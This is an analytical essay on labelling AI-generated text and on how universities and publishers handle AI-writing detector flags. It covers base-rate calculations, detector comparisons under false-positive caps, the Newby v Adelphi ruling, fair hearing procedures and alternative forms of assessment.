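Supporters of stricter labelling can object that the exemption for human review lets publishers withhold information many readers want. The supporters of German Wikipedia's ban value an encyclopedia because people wrote it, so an editor's check of generated text doesn't address their concern. Readers also can't see how carefully an editor checked. A newspaper that spent 30 seconds reviewing each generated report would break the rule, but its pages would look the same as those of one that spent half an hour.

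The exclusion of personal use leaves a larger gap. A hobbyist who earns nothing can post generated articles about a local election every day without labelling them. The chatbot's provider still has to mark the text, but few readers will check a post for that mark if they have no reason to doubt it.

The opposite objection is that readers would learn nothing from a label on everything. Suppose a city's website has 200 pages. Staff wrote 180 and corrected them with a program, while a chatbot wrote the other 20 and nobody reviewed them. If the city labelled all 200, residents couldn't tell which pages to treat with caution. The EU's rule requires a label only on the 20 that nobody checked. Honest writers would also lose some trust under wider labelling, judging by Schilke and Reimann's experiments on disclosure.

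For text that informs the public, the second objection is stronger. The main danger of an unreviewed page is error, which a review can correct but a label can only warn about. The exemption is worth having only if the reviews are real, so authorities need to ask publishers what their editors checked. The Commission says that a mark or label should not influence a decision on whether a text is illegal, which authorities must judge under the law that applies to its content.

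## Acting on a flag: how likely it is to be wrong, and what evidence settles the case

When a detector flags an essay, the teacher needs to know how likely it is that the student broke the rule. That depends on how many students cheat and how many use a program in ways the rule allows, as well as on the detector's false positive rate.

### How many flags fall on students who kept the rule

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays under a rule that lets students polish their own writing with a program but forbids generated essays. The flag rates below for polished and generated essays come from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which tested Pangram on abstracts from 2013–15. The 0.5% rate for unassisted essays is an assumption.

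| How the student wrote the essay | Essays | Flag rate | Flagged | Broke the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a program | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | No |
| Alone, then polished it with a program | 300 | 64% | 192 | No |
| Had a program generate it | 100 | 97% | 97 | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | | 292 | |

Only 97 of the 292 flags, or 33%, fall on students who broke the rule. But the flags were nearly always right about machine use, since a program had written or changed 289 of the flagged essays. If the university banned all machine help, 99% of the same flags would fall on students who broke the rule.

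The general formula is

share of flags on rule-breakers = (g × f_g) ÷ (u × f_u + p × f_p + g × f_g)

where u, p and g are the shares of unassisted, polished and generated essays, and f_u, f_p and f_g are the flag rates for each. In the example, that is 0.097 ÷ (0.003 + 0.192 + 0.097), or 0.33.

The next table keeps the 100 generated essays and varies the other numbers. Each cell gives the share of flags that fall on rule-breakers.

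| Polished essays, out of 1,000 | If 5% of them are flagged | If 20% are flagged | If 64% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| 300 | 84% | 61% | 33% |
| 600 | 75% | 44% | 20% |

The 64% comes from prompts that asked for rewriting, so essays with only their grammar corrected may be flagged less often. A university can't know which column applies to it until it measures the flag rate on its own students' corrected essays.

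The share of flags that are correct falls when students disguise machine-generated text. If half of the 100 cheats run their essays through a program that hides machine wording, and the detector catches only 4% of those essays, it flags about 50 cheats instead of 97. It still flags 195 honest students, so only about a fifth of its flags are correct.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. A student who writes 30 essays without AI, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰) if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because some people's prose looks more machine-like than others'. *AI and academic misconduct* summarises a student's complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. The student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, and that the university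 had agreed they had not used AI in that case. A second flag on the same person is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same habits of style may have caused both.

### Setting the limit before choosing the detector

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, proposes a way to control false positives. An institution first sets a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector flags no more than that share of known human texts, and compares how many machine texts each detector misses. This is fairer than giving every detector the same threshold, because a score of 0.5 means different things in different products.

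They tested the method on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four language models from 2024 and 2025. This table gives the share of machine passages that each detector missed, with the range across the four models:

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
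| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa, an open-source classifier | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero looks excellent when the false positive rate is capped at 1% and useless when it is capped at 0.5%. It flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave those passages very high scores. Meeting the 0.5% cap required a threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. A buyer who compared detectors at the stricter cap would reject GPTZero because of a handful of passages.

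Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it, since one passage out of 1,992 is 0.05%. Half the human passages were excerpts from novels and none were student essays, so a university would have to repeat the test on its own students' work.

Pangram also did well against the disguising program StealthGPT, missing at most 5% of its output, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. But Pangram almost always missed the output of the disguising program in the study of abstracts, so a buyer can't assume that a detector that works against one such program will work against another.

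Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes the cap as a maximum rate of false accusations. That is accurate only if the institution forbids all machine help and accuses everyone the detector flags. In the worked example, the detector flags three of 600 unassisted essays, which meets a cap of 0.5% exactly, but it also flags 192 students who polished their essays as the rule allowed.

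Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would protect students who use tools like Grammarly, because detectors would then be unlikely to flag their writing. They didn't test edited text, though, and in the study of abstracts, raising the threshold barely reduced how often Pangram flagged refined abstracts.

A university that permits correction could set a second cap, on flags for essays corrected in the permitted way. Suppose it allows the detector to flag at most 2% of those essays. In the worked example, the two caps together would allow wrong flags on six polished essays and about three unassisted ones. If the detector still caught 80 of the 100 generated essays, 90% of its flags would be right. If no threshold can meet both caps and still catch a useful number of generated essays, the detector can't help enforce that rule.

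### A score of 100% in New York

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for an essay in a world civilisation course. Turnitin's detector had given it an AI score of 100%. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped with the essay.

Three days after giving the zero, the professor met Newby and asked about Grammarly. According to the professor, Newby said that he had used it but that AI had not fabricated the essay. In his court petition, Newby says he denied using it to write the essay. Both accounts could be true, since Grammarly can correct sentences as well as compose them.

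Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI writing. The officer notified him that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal two days later.

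In January 2026 a judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. She gave four reasons:

- The professor's email had undermined the accusation.
- The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its student code promised.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
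- The officer who issued the decision also heard the appeal, which left Newby without a meaningful one.

Orion Newby won his lawsuit against Adelphi University, but the court did not decide who wrote his essay or whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found he did not use AI to cheat. When a student challenges a private university's discipline, New York courts ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. A university that gave students a fair hearing could use the same detector and win such a case.

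The workshop was a mild penalty, but Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. A university can't treat a first finding as trivial if it will count against the student later.

### From a flag to a decision

A flag should lead only to a closer look at the essay. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, critics of the detector often wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. At this stage the teacher should not accuse anyone or deduct marks, yet Newby received a zero before anyone had asked him a question.

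The teacher should start with what they can check in the essay itself. A reference to a book that doesn't exist gives the teacher something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove that a machine wrote the essay. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a postgraduate whose flagged essay contained "hallucinated" references. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly. The university agreed to reconsider its decision after the OIA raised concerns that it had not given detailed reasons.

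Running the essay through more detectors adds little, because they can share the same weaknesses. Uploading it to an outside company may also break privacy law, so the institution should determine whether this is legal before anyone does it.

If the teacher still has doubts, someone else should take over the case, preferably a small panel that includes a person who knows the subject. The teacher can explain the concern but shouldn't also decide the outcome.

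The panel should then ask for process evidence, meaning anything that shows how the student produced the essay. The most useful item is usually a dated version from before any correction. Notes, a document's version history and a saved conversation with a chatbot can also help. The value of an earlier version depends on how many honest students keep one. Take the 292 flagged students again, 195 of whom kept the rule, and suppose that 10% of the 97 cheats can fake a convincing earlier version. These are the shares who broke the rule in each group:

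| Honest students who keep an earlier version | Among students who produce one | Among students who can't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 186, or 5% | 87 of 106, or 82% |
| 50% | 10 of 108, or 9% | 87 of 184, or 47% |

A missing draft is strong evidence against a student if nearly all honest students keep their drafts, but if only half of them do, a student without one is about as likely to be honest as not. A school that wants to rely on drafts therefore has to tell students, before they start writing, to save them, as line 8 of the model rule does.

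A panel may also compare the essay with the student's earlier work. The OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* advises universities to say which pieces they are comparing, so that the student can explain any difference. A student may have had more time for one essay, or started using a permitted grammar tool. The OIA also advises checking whether a suspicion rests on assumptions about how a disabled person or a second-language speaker writes.

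### Hearing the writer

The student should see the evidence before the meeting, have time to prepare and be able to bring an adviser. The panel can then ask the student why they chose a source, what a difficult sentence means, or what they would change now. These questions work best soon after the student finishes writing. *AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) summarises a complaint from an international student who did badly in a *viva*, an oral examination about their own work, after Turnitin flagged the work. The student said they had forgotten parts of it because so much time had passed. They had used Grammarly, but thought the university allowed this because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint.

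A panel also needs to write down exactly what the student says. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a second-language speaker who said in a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. Asking what the student had typed and what they had copied might have settled the point. The OIA criticised the university for never considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

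The OIA upheld that complaint only in part. The panel had also found that the student had colluded with another person, and the OIA thought that finding reasonable. The flag had led the university to collusion, a breach of the rules that the detector isn't meant to find.

Sometimes a conversation confirms the suspicion. In another OIA case, examiners had concerns about a dissertation, and the student said during the viva that they had used AI to help write it. The student had not declared this on a form, as the university had asked. The student received a zero and complained to the OIA, which did not uphold the complaint. The admission and the missing declaration proved the breach, so the reliability of any detector didn't matter.

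The usual standard of proof in these cases is the balance of probability: a breach must be more likely than not. A flag that is right a third of the time falls well short of that. Under a total ban, the same flag might seem to meet the standard on its own, but only if the assumed flag rates hold for this kind of essay and writer. The panel would still need to hear from the student, who may have evidence that the calculation leaves out.

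Afterwards, the panel should explain its decision in writing, including which evidence it accepted and why. The OIA says that dissatisfied students have often not been told fully why the university concluded that they had misused AI, or have not had a fair chance to respond to the evidence. It recommends education rather than punishment for minor or first cases, which is sensible when a student may have misunderstood what a grammar tool does.

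Finally, someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the student's appeal. The law firm LCW draws this lesson from Newby's case in *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*.

### What fair review costs

Reviewing flags properly takes far more staff time than producing them. Jabarian and Imas put the cost of each correct flag at two to six US cents, depending on the detector. If reviewing a flagged essay takes half an hour, the 292 flags in the worked example take 146 hours, and staff spend two-thirds of that time on students who followed the rule.

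Formal cases take longer. The University of East Anglia counted 453 formal investigations of suspected plagiarism and collusion in 2023–24, according to its *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*. It estimated that just reading each file to see whether AI was involved would take ten minutes, or 75.5 hours in all. ABC News (October 2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct, mostly over AI, and that many of them had done nothing wrong.

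Some people want universities to collect process evidence from everyone. Goldbach (2026) argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that they should assess how an essay develops over several drafts as well as the finished text. A student who checks their grammar and a student who generates an essay would then leave different records. Goldbach, who founded a company that sells software for this, overstates the case by calling a draft history the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake, since a chatbot can invent drafts too.

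He says that the record should not be surveillance, but students may experience it that way if software logs every deletion. Students who know that a marker might read their abandoned paragraphs may stop trying out ideas they aren't sure of. The record also suits some writers badly, such as those who plan an essay on a long walk and type it in two hours, draft on paper, or dictate because typing hurts. Their version histories could show a nearly complete text appearing at once, much like an essay pasted from a chatbot.

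A less intrusive arrangement is to let students keep their own drafts and show them only if someone questions the essay. Students who write by hand could photograph their pages. Students with no drafts to show should be able to choose either to discuss the essay or to write a short piece under supervision.

### Writers whose editors use detectors

A publisher doesn't have to prove misconduct to turn a writer down, so a writer can lose work over a flag without a hearing. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which McGraw says she wrote entirely herself. McGraw believes she lost the job of writing a full book proposal because of the flags. The client told NPR that the scores were not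 the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and McGraw had no procedure for finding out. She now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to seem human. If other writers do the same, these changes will make some human prose worse without helping anyone identify machine-generated text.

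The science writer Janelle Shane could at least show that a detector was wrong. In late 2022 she tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. This could explain Shane's result, but not a flag on an unpublished sample like McGraw's.

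Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, estimates that machine-written submissions have increased his workload by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation."

That policy protects a writer's reputation, and it is reasonable for a magazine that rejects most stories anyway. But a writer whose style sets off the detector may get repeated rejections without learning why. An editor who likes a flagged story could ask for notes or an earlier draft before turning it down. When a publisher wants to cancel a signed contract, the writer has much more to lose and should get a hearing close to the one a student gets.

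### Switching detection off or keeping it

Some universities have decided that false flags do too much harm. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, recounts the calculation that led Vanderbilt University to switch off Turnitin's detector in 2023. Turnitin had reported a false positive rate of about 1%, and Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so it expected about 750 false flags. That is an upper estimate, because it assumes every paper was human-written. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many cheats the university would have caught.

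More recently, Indiana University's Kelley School of Business stopped approving detectors because it considers them "highly unreliable" and liable to flag human writing, according to Goldbach. That judgement is fair for many free tools, but the best commercial detectors produced very few false flags in Epoch AI's test and the study of admissions essays. A school that permits machine editing has a stronger reason to reject detectors, since even an accurate one will flag permitted work. Melbourne, which keeps Turnitin's detector, says that critics often have poor-quality free tools in mind and that it has procedures to limit the harm from false positives.

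The best argument for detection is that failing to look for cheating also harms honest students, who seldom know they have been harmed. Suppose one student spends two weeks on an essay and gets 62, while a classmate hands in a chatbot's essay and gets 70. If the marks count towards a scholarship, the first student is at a disadvantage. If employers stop trusting the degree, they will discount both students' grades.

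In a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 12% of UK undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024, according to Do. Some may have added only a sentence, and other students may have done so without admitting it. Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, notes that fewer students reported generating text directly than in 2025, and that students' anxiety about false accusations is declining.

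The best detectors can find much of this text when nobody has disguised it well. NPR describes a June 2026 study of 160 academic papers in which Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing. It did equally well on 40 machine-written papers that a person had reworked. Even in the worked example, where two-thirds of the flags fall on honest students, a flag raises the chance that an essay broke the rule from 10% to 33%. That makes a flag a useful reason for staff to ask questions, but giving the essay a zero on the flag alone would be harmful.

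A university can defend using a detector to choose which essays to ask about if it has measured how often the detector flags permitted uses and has enough staff to review the results. If it can't meet both conditions, switching the detector off is fairer to its students, but it then needs another way to protect the honest ones.

### Changing the assessment

The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, thinks universities should often change how they assess students. Its report on research with Advance HE, *Making AI work for students* (2026), draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. The report finds that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge those assessments are meant to test. It also finds that detectors don't identify AI use consistently, and that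 universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their policy.

The regulator concludes that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective. Some universities already hold more closed-book exams and presentations. The research relies on what people told the regulator, so it doesn't measure how many students earned degrees with machine-written work. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that number, because a supervised exam removes the need to guess who wrote the answer.

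On 11 November, Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported the regulator's expectations. Less than a week later, in the same publication's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost objected that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly. A three-hour exam can show whether a student knows the causes of the First World War, but not whether they can spend six weeks in an archive and revise an argument that no longer works. Unless the exam makes allowances for second-language and dyslexic writers, it also brings back the disadvantage that correction tools reduce.

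Oral exams have a different bias because, as Goldbach points out, they favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. The regulator also sees value in assignments that include AI as a professional would use it, such as finding the errors in a machine-written report. But a chatbot might find those errors too, so these assignments need careful design.

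One compromise is to keep the essay and talk to every student about it. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, questions about the finished program revealed differences in understanding that the program itself did not. Ten minutes with each of 1,000 students takes about 167 hours, only slightly more than the 146 hours for reviewing 292 flags. No one has to be accused first, and the conversations also catch students who disguised a generated essay. If the detector flagged only 5% of polished essays, there would be about 115 flags, and reviewing them would take 58 hours, much less than talking to every student.

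A course also doesn't need to secure every piece of work. It could base most of the grade on a supervised exam and a discussion of one long essay, and use the other essays mainly for feedback. A student who had a chatbot write the feedback essays would gain few marks and get less practice for the exam, so the teacher would have little reason to run them through a detector.
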